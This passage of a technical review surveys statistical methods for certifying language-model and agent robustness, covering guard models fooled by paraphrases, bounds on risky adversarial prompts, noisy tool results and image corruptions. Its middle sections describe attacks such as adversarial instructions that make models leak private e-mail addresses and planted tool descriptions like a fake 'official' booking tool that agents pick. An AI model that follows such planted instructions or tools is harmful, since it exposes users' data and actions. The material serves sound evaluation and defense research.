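*Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025) tests six guard models on paraphrased responses. Guard models are classifiers that score the safety of a chatbot's responses from 0 (unsafe) to 1 (safe), with a threshold of 0.5. One guard model scored "I am sorry, I cannot answer that." at 0.98 but "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations." at 0.41.

Pinneri and Louizos used a small language model, Qwen 1.5 4B, to write responses to prompts from a hate-speech dataset, paraphrase the responses and judge whether the paraphrases kept the meaning. They then measured how often a guard model gave at least one accepted paraphrase the opposite label from the original response. For responses confidently labeled safe, this happened in 0.06% to 0.80% of cases, depending on the guard model. For responses confidently labeled unsafe, it happened in 36% to 75% of cases,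 but this group was probably small, because the rates include round figures such as 50%, 60% and 75%.

These flip rates are not failure probabilities, because they grow with the number of paraphrases per response, each of which is another chance of a flip. They also compare each label with the original label rather than the truth, so a guard model that calls everything safe never flips. Similarly, one of the training methods in the study produced models with few flips but lower accuracy.

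The judge's accuracy is also uncertain. The study's main text reports a precision of over 90% on very similar sentences. The appendix describes a test on 1,379 sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. At the study's cutoff, only 64% of the pairs the judge accepted were equivalent, and it accepted 57% of all equivalent pairs. Requiring the judge to be at least 98% confident raised precision to 92% but lowered the share of equivalent pairs it accepted to 6.5%.

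The 64% doesn't apply to the paraphrases either, because only about a quarter of the test pairs were equivalent. The published counts imply that the judge accepted about 10% of the non-equivalent pairs. With the same error rates, about 2% of the accepted paraphrases would be invalid if 90% of the generator's output were valid, and about 15% if half were. A newer model may judge better, but testers still need to read a sample of the paraphrases it accepts.

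Some of the published examples look doubtful. One changes "Don't let anyone in" to "Prevent any unauthorized access", which raised the safety score from 0.21 to 0.90. The second sentence allows authorized people in, so a different score may be reasonable.

Judge errors can't explain all of the instability, however. Pinneri and Louizos also used two sets of paraphrases that people wrote and checked, one of refusals and one of agreements. The larger LLaMA Guard model gave "I am sorry, I cannot assist with that." an average score of 0.98 across prompts, but for at least one prompt, that sentence's score differed by 0.96 from the original refusal's.

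### Whether the result depends on the generator

One objection to using a generator is that it tests only the wordings it tends to produce. If it always produces complete, polite sentences, running more trials won't show how the system handles fragments or dialect. The failure rate would then depend as much on which wordings the generator produces as on the system's reliability.

The guard-model study offers some evidence for this. Pinneri and Louizos also tested paraphrases in four unusual styles: Shakespearean English, legal language, melodrama and pirate talk. They repeated the test after training the guard models to give similar scores to all plain paraphrases of a response. The table shows the flip rates for confidently safe responses.

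| Guard model | Plain paraphrases | Unusual styles | Unusual styles after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA Guard 8B | 0.25% | 6.5% | 10.0% |
| LLaMA Guard 1B | 0.80% | 13.3% | 17.0% |
| Granite Guardian 8B | 0.06% | 18.9% | 26.9% |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 0.77% | 49.4% | 30.3% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 0.58% | 9.7% | 4.0% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 0.49% | 11.5% | 10.2% |

For every model, the flip rate was at least 16 times higher with the unusual styles. The training reduced the average flip rate on plain paraphrases by 45% to 81%. In the unusual styles, it increased flips among confidently safe responses for three of the six models but reduced flips among confidently unsafe responses for all six, so some of the improvement carried over.

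The comparison is imperfect because the two tests may not have used the same responses, and pirate talk may change the meaning more often than plain paraphrasing does. The experiment also varied the style of the paraphrases and did not compare generators. But the gap is large enough that the choice of prompt could decide whether a system passes.

One reply to the objection is to use several generators. The tester can mix them in stated proportions or require the system to pass with each one separately. Separate tests are more informative, because an equal mixture would average failure rates of 0.2% and 6% to 3.1% and hide the difference. Still, generators trained on similar text may favor the same kinds of paraphrase.

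Human rewrites avoid this problem, and Pinneri and Louizos recommend them for future tests. But they are expensive, and a handful of carefully chosen sentences is not a random sample. Testers could collect thousands of rewrites and draw from them at random, but the guarantee would then cover only that collection unless the writers were a random sample of users. People who see the original sentence may also copy its words, so describing a situation and asking them to write their own question would give more natural variety.

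Logged messages from real users are the best source for a forecast, since they contain the fragments and spelling mistakes that people write. But someone has to group the messages that share a correct answer, and that grouping brings back judge errors. Few companies will have 1,000 messages about the same tablet and a child of the same age, and a new product has no logs. A smaller log can still help if the tester gives the generator real messages as examples to imitate. Publishing the failure rate for each source would show readers how much the choice of source matters.

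### Rewrites that follow rules

Testers can also write rules for harmless changes instead of using a generator. In *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models*, Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026) changed the layout of prompts, for example from "Option 1:" to "Option i.", or added typing errors, invisible characters and formatting marks. These changes are far less varied than paraphrases, but they rarely need a judge. One of the tasks, however, asks how often a word occurs in a sentence, and a typing error in that word can change the correct count.

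They tested three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on nine classification tasks, using 200 examples per task and 200 variations of each example for each type of change. For each model, they kept only tasks on which it did well with unchanged prompts and lost more than 1% of its accuracy with changed ones. The results therefore describe sensitive tasks rather than typical ones.

Zhou and colleagues guarantee that the model answers at least 90% of a certified example's variations correctly. They certify an example if its margin is larger than the average shift caused by the variations plus an allowance for their spread. The margin is the distance between the model's internal representation of the prompt and the point where a wrong answer would win. They certified 8% to 32% of the examples on average with the less conservative of two inequalities, depending on the model and the type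 of change, and 0% to 12% with the stricter one.

Accuracy on variations of the certified examples was close to 100%, but the method did not certify many other reliable examples. On a task of choosing story titles, it certified none for Qwen, although the model's accuracy on the changed prompts was 92%.

A second guarantee covers future examples from the same source. If $s$ of $m$ examples are certified, then with 95% confidence the model's accuracy on randomly changed prompts is at least

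$$0.9 \times \max\left(0,\ \frac{s}{m} - \sqrt{\frac{\ln 40}{2m}}\right).$$

The published figures correspond to $m = 70$, which makes the square root 0.16. The formula then guarantees an accuracy of only 30% if half of the examples are certified, and at most 75% even if all of them are. The reported averages ranged from 0.4% to 19%. Adjusting the models to cancel the average shift raised this range to 4.6% to 43%, but usually lowered accuracy on unchanged prompts.

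Much of this weakness comes from the inequalities rather than the changes to the text. If a model answers all 200 random variations of an example correctly, we can conclude from that count alone, with 95% confidence, that its failure rate on such variations is at most 1.5%. This requires no access to the model's internals.

### Guarantees over distributions of prompts

Running a chatbot once on each rewritten prompt gives a single count that reflects both the choice of prompts and the chatbot's randomness. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) instead calculates bounds on the probability of an acceptable response to each prompt, and samples only the prompts.

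BEAVER builds a tree of possible responses and always extends the most probable unfinished one. A fixed judge checks each completed response. In the paper's toy example, a model must write a command that lists files. After eight runs of the model, acceptable responses have a total probability of 0.58, a dangerous response has 0.09, and the remaining 0.33 is undecided. The probability of an acceptable response is therefore between 0.58 and 0.91.

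For the main experiments, Wadhwa and colleagues combined ordinary requests with random instructions designed to make a model misbehave. They drew 300 such prompts for each of three tasks and called a prompt risky if BEAVER proved that the probability of a bad response was above 10%. The table gives 95% confidence intervals for the share of prompts that are risky.

| Model | Leaks private e-mail addresses | Writes insecure code | Writes toxic text |
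|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 45–57% | 29–40% | 14–23% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 43–54% | 33–45% | 90–96% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48–60% | 34–46% | 83–91% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 47–58% | 27–38% | 26–37% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 45–56% | 46–57% | 90–96% |

The intervals are 6 to 12 percentage points wide, but they leave out the uncertainty about undecided prompts, which BEAVER counts as not risky. On the code task, 120 to 161 of the 300 prompts remained undecided. For Qwen3-4B, 103 were risky, 54 were safe and 143 were undecided, so the true share of risky prompts in the sample could be anywhere from 34% to 82%. The study can therefore show that a model is often unsafe, but it gives much weaker evidence that one is safe. Responses were also at most 32 tokens long, and the calculation becomes harder as they get longer.

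These are average-case results because the ordinary request is also random. The privacy task used 50 requests, with about six prompts for each. Six trials without a failure would only bound a request's failure rate at 39%, so a smoothed guarantee would need far more prompts per request.

Chaudhary and colleagues come closer to a smoothed guarantee by combining Lumos with BEAVER. They wrote a separate specification for each of ten requests for private e-mail addresses and drew 50 random sets of adversarial instructions for each. The average lower and upper limits on the probability that a response contained no private data were 0.39 and 0.90 for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, and 0.52 and 0.76 for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model.

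Most of this width comes from the small sample. With 50 prompts, their statistical method adds a margin of at least 0.21 on each side, even if all the results are identical, so a model that never leaked anything could be certified as safe only 79% of the time. Reducing the margin to 0.01 would take about 1,000 prompts. Counting failures in one response per prompt gave a much better-looking interval of 0.94 to 0.99 for both models. Chaudhary and colleagues explain that this count covers only responses under the models' default sampling settings, while BEAVER considers all possible responses. The specification should therefore also include the settings of the system under test.

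Neither study used paraphrases, but a paraphrase generator could replace the random instructions without changing the statistics. Each request also needs its own bound, because the Qwen model's average of 0.52 to 0.76 does not show how much the results differed between requests. For seven of the ten requests, the lower limit on its probability of not leaking private data was between 0.54 and 0.79. For the other three, the upper limit was 0.21, so it leaked private data at least 79% of the time.

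## Choosing perturbations for agents

An agent is a program in which a language model chooses an action, such as searching a database or sending a payment, reads the result and chooses again until it has finished a task. It acts by calling other programs, known as tools. An agent can receive noisy input at every step, while a text classifier receives it only once, before it answers. The agent's choices also affect what input it receives next.

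The formula for a smoothed guarantee still applies if the starting input $x$ is a task in its normal surroundings and $K$ covers everything random during a run. Each complete run is one trial. If a refund agent makes 50 calls in each of 20 runs, the tester has 20 trials, not 1,000, because the calls within a run depend on one another. Even if all 20 runs succeed, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure probability is about 14%.

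### Where randomness can enter a run

The table lists seven entry points, with an example of each for an agent that handles refunds for an online shop.

| Entry point | Real source | Example |
|---|---|---|
| User request | People reword, forget or contradict things | The customer leaves out the order number |
| Procedures | Manuals go out of date | The agent reads last year's refund rules |
| Carried-over context | Summaries and notes from earlier steps contain mistakes | A summary gives the wrong purchase date |
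| Tool descriptions | Documentation stops matching the software | The description says dollars, but the tool expects cents |
| Tool pool | Outside publishers add new tools | A new tool calls itself the "official" refund service |
| Tool faults | Services get overloaded, break down or return old data | The payment service times out |
| The agent's own actions | Models choose at random, and networks lose or delay messages | The agent sends the same refund twice |

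Each row needs its own evidence about how often the problem occurs. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) names a likely cause for each kind of tool fault: slow services for timeouts, version mismatches for changes in data format, and caches (stores of recent results) for stale data. A retry can fix a timeout but not stale data, which also produces no error message to warn the agent.

Some changes alter the correct response. If the customer leaves out the order number, the agent should ask for it, but a judge that checks for an immediate refund would count the question as a failure. The test then needs a simulated customer who can answer.

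### Noise on the agent's own actions

In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error from rewards, a simple way to model unreliable actions is to replace some of them at random. Let $\pi(a \mid s)$ be the probability that the agent chooses action $a$ in situation $s$, and let $A$ be the set of possible actions. If a random action replaces the chosen one with probability $\eta$, the agent's behavior becomes

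$$\tilde{\pi}(a \mid s) = (1-\eta)\,\pi(a \mid s) + \frac{\eta}{|A|}.$$

This is a reasonable model of a small robot with four motor commands. Its wheels can slip, all four commands are always available, and a wrong command usually moves the robot a few centimeters, which the next command can correct.

Uniform replacement makes much less sense for database calls. If the tester draws from all possible strings, the database will reject nearly every one, and the noise will be almost harmless. If the tester draws from a list of ten valid commands, "delete all records" may be as likely as "look up a record", and the failure rate then depends mainly on how the tester wrote the list. Neither version resembles a fault that databases have in practice.

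Random replacement can also make a task impossible. Suppose the noise turns 2% of calls into irreversible mistakes. About 64% of runs with 50 calls would contain at least one, so even a perfect agent would fail most of the time.

Other kinds of action noise are easier to connect to a real source:

- The model makes the same decision again. This captures the randomness in its own choices, and the tester doesn't have to invent a distribution, because rerunning the model provides one.
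- The agent calls the right tool with a wrong argument, such as a similar customer number or a date with the day and month swapped. Records of calls that people later corrected can show how often this happens.
- A call happens twice. The payment service sends a refund but its confirmation gets lost, so the agent tries again and the customer gets paid twice.
- A call arrives late. The agent sees a free seat on a flight, but someone else has taken it by the time the booking goes through.

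Changes to the model itself can also affect its actions. Companies often shrink a trained model before they deploy it, by removing parts (pruning) or storing its numbers less precisely (quantization). In *Learning Perturbation Robust Policies for LLM Agents with Stable Optimization*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) consider such changes more appropriate for language-model agents than adding noise to their actions. Removing 20% of the channels in the model's feed-forward layers reduced an agent's success in WebShop, a simulated online store, to nearly zero.

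They train agents to tolerate these changes by adding Gaussian noise to the same channels, but acknowledge that the changes at deployment are generally unknown and that the Gaussian is a convenient stand-in. For a guarantee, a company can often just test the version it ships. A pruned model, for example, is one fixed model, so the company doesn't need a distribution over possible versions.

### How errors compound

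If each step of a task succeeds 99% of the time and the steps are independent, a run of 50 steps succeeds with probability

$$0.99^{50} \approx 0.605.$$

The same fault rate per call can be mild for a short task and harsh for a long one. A rate of 1% affects about 3% of runs with three calls, but about 40% of runs with 50. For 99% of 50-step runs to succeed, a step could fail only about once in 5,000.

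This calculation assumes the agent never fixes a mistake. If it fixes nine out of ten, only 0.1% of steps leave an unfixed mistake, and 95% of runs succeed.

Whether errors are independent matters just as much. Suppose that in 1% of runs the agent misreads the request and gets all 50 steps wrong, while the other runs contain no errors. Each step is still correct 99% of the time, but 99% of runs succeed, compared with 60% if errors were independent. The failure rate per step is the same in both cases, so the tester has to run complete tasks to tell them apart.

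### Faulty tools and reworded requests

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on complete tasks under three kinds of change. They used five paraphrases of each task, injected tool faults with a probability of 0.2, and changed the format of the tools' interfaces, for example by renaming fields. The tasks came from GAIA, which requires web browsing and work with files, and τ-bench, which simulates customer service. They used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench because other researchers had found errors in the rest, including wrong answer keys.

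Rabanser and colleagues score robustness by dividing an agent's accuracy under a perturbation by its ordinary accuracy, capped at 1. Most models scored close to 1 for tool faults and interface changes, but scores for paraphrases differed clearly between models. The researchers find it counterintuitive that models handle technical failures well but still have trouble with changes in wording.

The score compares each agent only with itself. An agent that completes 40% of tasks with or without faults gets a perfect score, so the score can't replace a limit on the failure probability. A score near 1 could also mean that the faults were too mild, and Rabanser and colleagues note that they tested only some of the changes agents meet in practice.

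Testing at several fault rates helps show whether an agent is robust or the test is just easy. *Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 161 workflow tasks and disrupted each tool call independently with a probability of 0, 0.2, 0.4 or 0.6. The disruptions were 35% "too many requests" errors, 35% server errors, and 30% delays of two to four seconds.

As the rate rose, the share of tasks that a model completed at least once in three attempts hardly changed, but the share it completed all three times fell by up to 24 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.6, the most resilient of the three models, completed 81% of tasks at least once at the lowest rate and 77% at the highest. The share it completed all three times fell from 71% to 56.5%.

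Counting a task as passed after one success in three attempts hides a lot of unreliability. An agent with an 80% chance of success on each attempt will succeed at least once in three attempts 99% of the time, but will succeed on all three only 51% of the time. A smoothed guarantee is about the chance of success on a single attempt, and three attempts are far too few to support such a guarantee.

The faults in this test are also milder than a rate of 0.6 suggests. Because some disruptions are only delays, a call returns an error 42% of the time, and three tries in a row all return errors only 7% of the time. Real outages can last for minutes, so a retry a second later is likely to hit the same outage. To model outages, a tester should take their starting times and lengths from service records instead of deciding separately whether each call fails.

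How well an agent recovers from faults may depend on the software around the model. Gupta compared a simple agent, which alternates between reasoning and acting, with one that also reflects on its failures. The simple agent recovered from 38 of 47 faults and the reflective one from 35 of 52. The difference is small enough to be due to chance, and the experiment used only 20 tasks and older models. Still, a guarantee should specify the whole system it covers, including its retry rules, not just the model.

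Judging a run also takes more than reading the conversation. In a comparison by Ye and colleagues, a language model that judged full transcripts missed 12 of the 27 safety violations that their combination of automatic rules and model judgments found. It missed the same 12 when it was also given the server logs. When a specification forbids a particular call, the judge should be a program that searches the record for that call.

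### False and missing information

Many of the problems in the table of entry points, unlike timeouts and server errors, produce no error message. For *AgentNoiseBench*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied logs of real interactions to find which problems are common and harmful. They identified five kinds of user noise, including ambiguous and contradictory instructions, and five kinds of tool noise, including failed calls, incomplete results and false information.

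Across 24 models, these problems reduced accuracy by an average of 20.8%. Tool noise usually hurt performance more than user noise. On τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, GPT-5.2 succeeded on 81% of tasks without noise, 72% with user noise and 61% with tool noise.

This seems to contradict the finding that agents cope well with tool faults but not with rewording, but the two studies used different noise. Rabanser and colleagues injected technical faults and paraphrased requests without changing their meaning, while the tool noise in *AgentNoiseBench* includes plausible but false results. A claim that agents are "robust to tool noise" therefore means little unless it specifies the noise.

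Wang and colleagues took the categories of noise from the logs but set its severity by a search. They looked for the noise-generator instructions that most reduced a strong reference agent's performance while keeping each task solvable. They then used the same instructions for every model, which makes the comparison between models fair. But the logs show only that people give contradictory instructions, not that those instructions are as damaging as the noise the search selected, so the resulting failure rates are not forecasts of how often agents will fail in real use.

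Noise in the middle of a run did more damage than noise at the beginning or end for most of the models tested. A perturbation model for agents therefore has to specify when problems occur, as well as which ones and how often.

### Twelve families of change

*AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han et al., 2026) organizes the problems more systematically. It changes one of four targets: the user's request, the procedures, the carried-over context or the tool descriptions. For each target, it removes information, adds irrelevant information or replaces correct information with false information, which gives 12 families.

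They applied all 12 perturbations to 25 tasks from each of two benchmarks and ran ten models once on every version. APEX-Agents contains professional work in banking, consulting and corporate law, while Toolathlon contains long tasks across everyday software. A language model wrote each change, and another checked that it affected only one target and left the task solvable. When necessary information was missing, the agent had to ask a simulated user for it.

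All ten models did worse on both benchmarks. The average score fell from 70.3 to 55.0 on APEX-Agents, a relative loss of 21.8%, and from 25.0 to 18.4 on Toolathlon, a loss of 26.4%. Models with similar ordinary scores could have very different drops. On APEX-Agents, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's score fell from 84.0 to 80.3, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash's fell from 88.0 to 47.0.

The models' robustness rankings on the two benchmarks were nearly unrelated. Kimi-K3's performance fell the least on APEX-Agents, by 2.5%, but fell by 28.1% on Toolathlon. For the five models with detailed results, faulty procedures and irrelevant information did the most damage on APEX-Agents, while missing information in the user's request stood out as harmful on Toolathlon. Xu and colleagues conclude that developers should measure robustness in the environment where they plan to use an agent.

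That advice is sensible, but some of the disagreement between the rankings may be chance. Qwen3.8-Max scored 12.0 on the unchanged Toolathlon tasks (three successes out of 25) and 7.1 on the changed ones, a relative loss of 40.8%. One fewer success on the unchanged tasks would have made the loss 11%, and one more would have made it 56%. Measurements this noisy would produce different rankings even if each model were equally robust in both environments.

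The average losses also weight the 12 families equally. That is a fair way to cover a range of problems, but the weights don't reflect how often each problem occurs. A company whose customers regularly forget details should expect a different loss from one whose manuals are out of date.

In tests of one model, Hunyuan-3-High, rewriting a tool's description lowered success by 21.1 percentage points, while adding a fake tool or removing a real one lowered it by only about five. The groups contained only 19 to 23 cases each, and their tasks differed, but Xu and colleagues plausibly suggest that the gap arises because a missing tool causes an obvious error, while a tool with a false description still runs. The number of words or tools changed is therefore a poor measure of a perturbation's size.

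The other result comes from 30 runs in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed a changed version of a task after completing the original. In 27 of them, the model's written reasoning contained no mention of a possible problem. The most common first mistake, in 13 runs, was to accept a false value and use it in later steps. Any assumption that agents repair most of their errors, such as the nine in ten used above, therefore needs evidence that they repair errors of this kind.

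### How much the result depends on the generator

The tool pool allows an unusually direct test of the objection that the choice of noise is arbitrary, because one study measured the same agent with several generators. *Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection* (Yeon, Chaudhary and Singh, 2025) examines agents that choose from public collections of tools, where anyone can publish a tool and describe it as they like.

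Their agent has a pool of 300 tools. A search program finds the ten whose descriptions best match the user's request, and a language model picks one. In each round, a second language model, the generator, adds five tools that look suitable but don't do the job. For a request to book a meeting room, it wrote a tool called "TimeBridge Pro [official]" that couldn't book anything, and the agent chose it over the real booking tool.

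A trial works as follows:

1. The tester draws a user request at random.
2. The generator reads the request and writes five distracting tools. A program then copies technical details from real tools and adds labels such as "v2" or "[enterprise]".
3. The agent chooses a tool, and a judge decides whether it can do the job.
4. If the choice was right, the generator sees it and writes five new tools that are meant to be more persuasive. These replace the previous five.
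5. The trial counts as a success only if the agent chooses correctly in all ten rounds.

The generator adapts within each trial but resets between trials, so the trials are independent and the Clopper–Pearson bound is valid. With 1,000 trials, the 95% upper limit on the probability of success was 0.20.

Yeon and colleagues repeated the test with two generators that don't react to the agent. One keeps rewriting its tools without seeing what the agent chose. The other writes ten candidates and keeps the one the search program ranks highest. The table also shows results for near-duplicates of real tools, meant to push the real ones off the list of ten, and for tools that require more access than the user has.

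| Generator | Distractors | Near-duplicates | Excessive access |
|---|---|---|---|
| No inserted tools | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Best of ten candidates | 0.43 | 0.27 | 0.86 |
| Rewrites without feedback | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.79 |
| Reacts to the agent's choices | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.65 |

For distractors, changing the generator alone more than doubles the limit, from 0.20 to 0.43. Other settings matter just as much. Using one round instead of ten gives a limit of 0.50, and using five gives 0.30. Inserting one tool per round instead of five gives 0.39, and inserting ten gives 0.09. A developer could therefore choose settings that raise the limit, or a critic settings that lower it, without changing the agent.

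Smaller details made little difference. Doubling the list of persuasive labels, choosing labels with different probabilities, or letting the generator see all the agent's earlier choices changed the limit for distractors by at most 0.02. The result depends mostly on how many tools the publishers can insert, how often they can revise them, and whether they can see what the agent chooses. These are facts about a particular collection of tools, so the result isn't entirely arbitrary.

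The reactive generator represents a publisher who can watch the agent's response to a request and rewrite the tools up to nine times. That is realistic for a common request to a public agent, which a publisher can try out in advance, but less so for a private one. When tools written against one model were tried unchanged on another, the limits ranged from 0.32 to 0.55. Every trial also contains the full number of inserted tools, and Yeon and colleagues don't measure how often an agent encounters any in real use.

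The figure of 0.20 is also not directly comparable with 0.81, because 0.81 apparently describes a single choice, whereas 0.20 requires ten correct choices in a row. An agent that chose correctly 77% of the time, independently in each round, would get through ten rounds only 7% of the time even without distractors. Choices for the same request are far from independent, so the true figure would be higher, but finding it would require a ten-round test without inserted tools. The one-round limit of 0.50 is the fairest comparison with 0.81, and it still shows a large effect.

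For tools that demand excessive access, the table lists a limit of 0.86 with the best-of-ten generator, which is higher than the limit with no inserted tools. This is puzzling because adding distractions shouldn't make an agent choose better, so the two figures probably don't measure quite the same thing.

The choice of generator can change which defense looks best. When the generator produced near-duplicates, a search program that removes near-identical tools raised the limit from 0.20 to 0.45, the highest of the five defenses. When the generator took each defense into account, the same program reached only 0.24, and the best defense was SecAlign, a method of training models to resist planted instructions, at 0.27. A company that tested only with the first generator would have wrongly chosen the search program over SecAlign.

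### Why an upper limit on success cannot show safety

Yeon and colleagues put an upper limit on an agent's probability of success, whereas a smoothed guarantee limits the probability of failure. If success is at most 20% likely, the agent fails at least 80% of the time under this perturbation model, which is strong evidence that it is fragile. A high upper limit is not evidence that an agent is safe, because running fewer trials raises the limit and makes the agent look better. For example, an agent that succeeds in one of two trials gets an upper limit of 97%, since two trials can rule out very little.

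To show that an agent is safe, a tester needs a lower limit on its success rate. One success in two trials gives a lower limit of only 2.5%. The same trials also give the upper limit, so the tester can publish both without running more.

The objection about arbitrary noise is also weaker against evidence of fragility. One plausible generator is enough to show that an agent is fragile, and a critic who considers it too harsh has to explain why real publishers couldn't act the same way. A developer who wants to show that an agent is safe has to argue that the generator is at least as demanding as the tools the agent will meet. Yeon and colleagues say that a stronger generator could give a lower limit.

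Their results don't describe the strongest current systems, because the agents used small open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters. Each trial also draws a new user request, so the limits are average-case figures. The judge's errors matter less, because it agreed with human reviewers on 186 of 200 outcomes, and correcting for the choices it wrongly approved would lower the two limits of 0.20 by at most 0.05.

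### Errors that occur together

Most of these experiments change one thing at a time, but a single fault can affect several parts of a tool's result at once. *CAGE* (Delattre, Wang and Cao, 2026) proves that an agent's decision can be safe under each of two kinds of error alone but unsafe under both together. The same problem arose with certificates for text and images.

In their example, an agent is about to approve a transaction. A tool has returned a risk score of 0.46 and labeled it a credit check result. The rules permit approval up to a score of 0.60 for a credit check, but only up to 0.52 for a sanctions screen. The label could be wrong, and the true score could be up to 0.10 higher.

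| Error | Score | Highest permitted score | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.46 | 0.60 | Safe |
| Score only | 0.56 | 0.60 | Safe |
| Label only | 0.46 | 0.52 | Safe |
| Both | 0.56 | 0.52 | Unsafe |

In general, let $q$ be the looser threshold, $\Delta$ the gap between the two thresholds and $\varepsilon$ the largest error in the score. Separate checks miss the danger when the reported score $x$ satisfies

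$$q - \Delta - \varepsilon < x \le \min(q-\varepsilon,\ q-\Delta).$$

This range has length $\min(\Delta, \varepsilon)$ and runs from 0.42 to 0.50 in the example. Such cases made up 3.5% to 12% of the decisions in the settings that Delattre and colleagues tested. One setting used the income limits for French social housing, which vary by zone. Checking only the reported values approved all 1,773 of these cases, while checking every permitted combination approved none.

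*CAGE* gives a worst-case guarantee, but the same lesson applies to smoothed guarantees. Suppose 1% of records have the wrong label and 5% have a true score more than 0.06 above the reported one. If the errors are independent, both occur in 0.05% of records. If the same outdated cache causes both, they could occur together in up to 1% of records, 20 times as many. Testing each error separately would show no failures in either case, so the perturbation model has to include the dependence between the errors.

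Delattre and colleagues also show how to measure the scale instead of assuming it. They caused each of seven kinds of fault 4,000 times in the software that passes results to the agent. They set the limit at 0.10 because 95% of the faults that the method is meant to cover, which changed one label at a time, moved the score by less than that. In transaction data, scores drifted beyond this limit after about ten seconds, so an agent that relies on older results needs a larger limit or fresh data.

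These measurements give the size of the errors but not how often they occur. Delattre and colleagues say they haven't measured how common such cases are in deployed agents, and their guarantee covers one decision rather than a whole run. A tester would still need fault rates from a working system to turn these limits into a smoothed guarantee.

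## Checking the chosen noise against real changes in the data

A perturbation model can look realistic and still predict failures poorly, because real changes may cause failures that artificial ones don't. A natural distribution shift is a difference between test data and deployment data that arises in the world rather than from a formula, such as when a company replaces its cameras, a hospital buys a different scanner, or winter arrives. A low failure rate under artificial noise is weak evidence about failures in use unless systems that cope well with the noise also cope well with natural shifts. If they do, testing with noise is an easier alternative to collecting new data.

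### Separating robustness from accuracy

The obvious comparison is between each system's accuracy on noisy data and its accuracy on naturally shifted data. But a system that is better on ordinary data usually does better on both, which makes the two look related even if resistance to noise contributes nothing. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, deal with this by defining effective robustness:

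$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f)).$$

Here $\mathrm{acc}_1$ is the accuracy of model $f$ on ordinary data, $\mathrm{acc}_2$ is its accuracy on shifted data, and $\beta(x)$ is the shifted accuracy typical of models with ordinary accuracy $x$. The function $\beta$ is estimated by converting accuracies to log-odds and fitting a line to the results for models without any special training for robustness.

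In their example, the shift lowers model A's accuracy from 80% to 75% and model B's from 90% to 76%. They don't give a baseline for these two models. If we assume the shift typically multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 0.6, A's odds of 4 to 1 would become 2.4 to 1, an accuracy of 70.6%. B's odds of 9 to 1 would become 5.4 to 1, an accuracy of 84.4%.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on ordinary data | 80% | 90% |
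| Accuracy on shifted data | 75% | 76% |
| Typical shifted accuracy for such a model | 70.6% | 84.4% |
| Effective robustness | +4.4 points | −8.4 points |

B is still the better choice for the shifted data because it is right slightly more often. Effective robustness instead helps determine whether a noise test provides any information that an ordinary accuracy test doesn't.

### The 2020 comparison

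Taori and colleagues evaluated 204 ImageNet classifiers under 213 test conditions. The artificial conditions included 38 corruptions, such as noise, blur and simulated fog, as well as small adversarial changes. The seven natural shifts used only unmodified images. One of them was ImageNetV2, a new test set collected by repeating ImageNet's original procedure.

For models with special training or extra data, effective robustness to corruptions had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2, which accounts for about 6% of the variation. For adversarial changes, the correlation was −0.05.

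Robustness to altered brightness or Gaussian blur was more closely related to robustness on newly collected datasets than these averages were. Robustness to adversarial changes had the closest link with robustness to small differences between neighboring video frames. Despite the correlation for brightness and blur, models trained on images altered in these ways did not have substantial effective robustness on the new datasets.

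A model's effective robustness can also rise while its accuracy on shifted data falls. On one set of video frames, models trained against attacks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points, but those based on the ResNet-50 network were on average 8.5 points less accurate on the shifted frames than an ordinarily trained ResNet-50.

ImageNetV2 is a hard case for any noise test because ordinary accuracy predicted accuracy on it almost perfectly. This left very little effective robustness to predict, and some of that was probably measurement error. However, Taori and colleagues reached similar conclusions with their other natural shifts. They noted that they had covered only a few of the shifts that exist.

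### Choosing a better mixture of corruptions

Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021) replied the next year in *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*. They suspected that the standard sets of corruptions were badly chosen. For example, a set with three kinds of grain and one change of color mostly measures resistance to grain.

One study sorted 40 corruptions into six groups, according to how much training on one corruption helped with another. The researchers then assembled thousands of random sets of these corruptions and measured how much accuracy 21 models lost on each set and on five natural datasets. Three properties of a set raised the average correlation between the loss on that set and the loss on natural data.

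| Property | Low setting | High setting |
|---|---|---|
| Groups represented, with 6 corruptions | 2 groups: 0.668 | 6 groups: 0.716 |
| Balance between groups, with 12 corruptions | Least balanced: 0.680 | Equal numbers: 0.740 |
| Number of corruptions, with 6 equal groups | 6 corruptions: 0.716 | 18 corruptions: 0.748 |

The two standard sets averaged 0.702 and 0.650, below the best random sets. On ImageNetV2, the standard sets did better, scoring 0.857 and 0.920 against 0.785 for those random sets, and Laugros and colleagues could not explain why.

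These correlations are far higher than 0.24, probably in large part because the two studies measured different things. Laugros and colleagues used the plain loss of accuracy, which a model's ordinary accuracy can affect. They say the ordinary accuracies were comparable, but their models ranged from a small ResNet-18 to much larger networks. Their study shows that varied noise helps predict which models will lose the most accuracy, but not how much the noise adds to an ordinary test.

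Their advice is still useful to anyone choosing noise for images. Five kinds of noise that affect an image differently are more informative than five kinds of grain.

### Newer vision models

The most favorable recent evidence for artificial noise comes from Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* They tested models that label every pixel of a street scene, using both artificial corruptions and photographs of similar streets in real fog, rain, snow and darkness. Average scores on the two kinds of images had a correlation of 0.759, but the correlation varied widely between individual pairs of artificial and real corruptions.

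| Artificial corruption | Real condition | Correlation |
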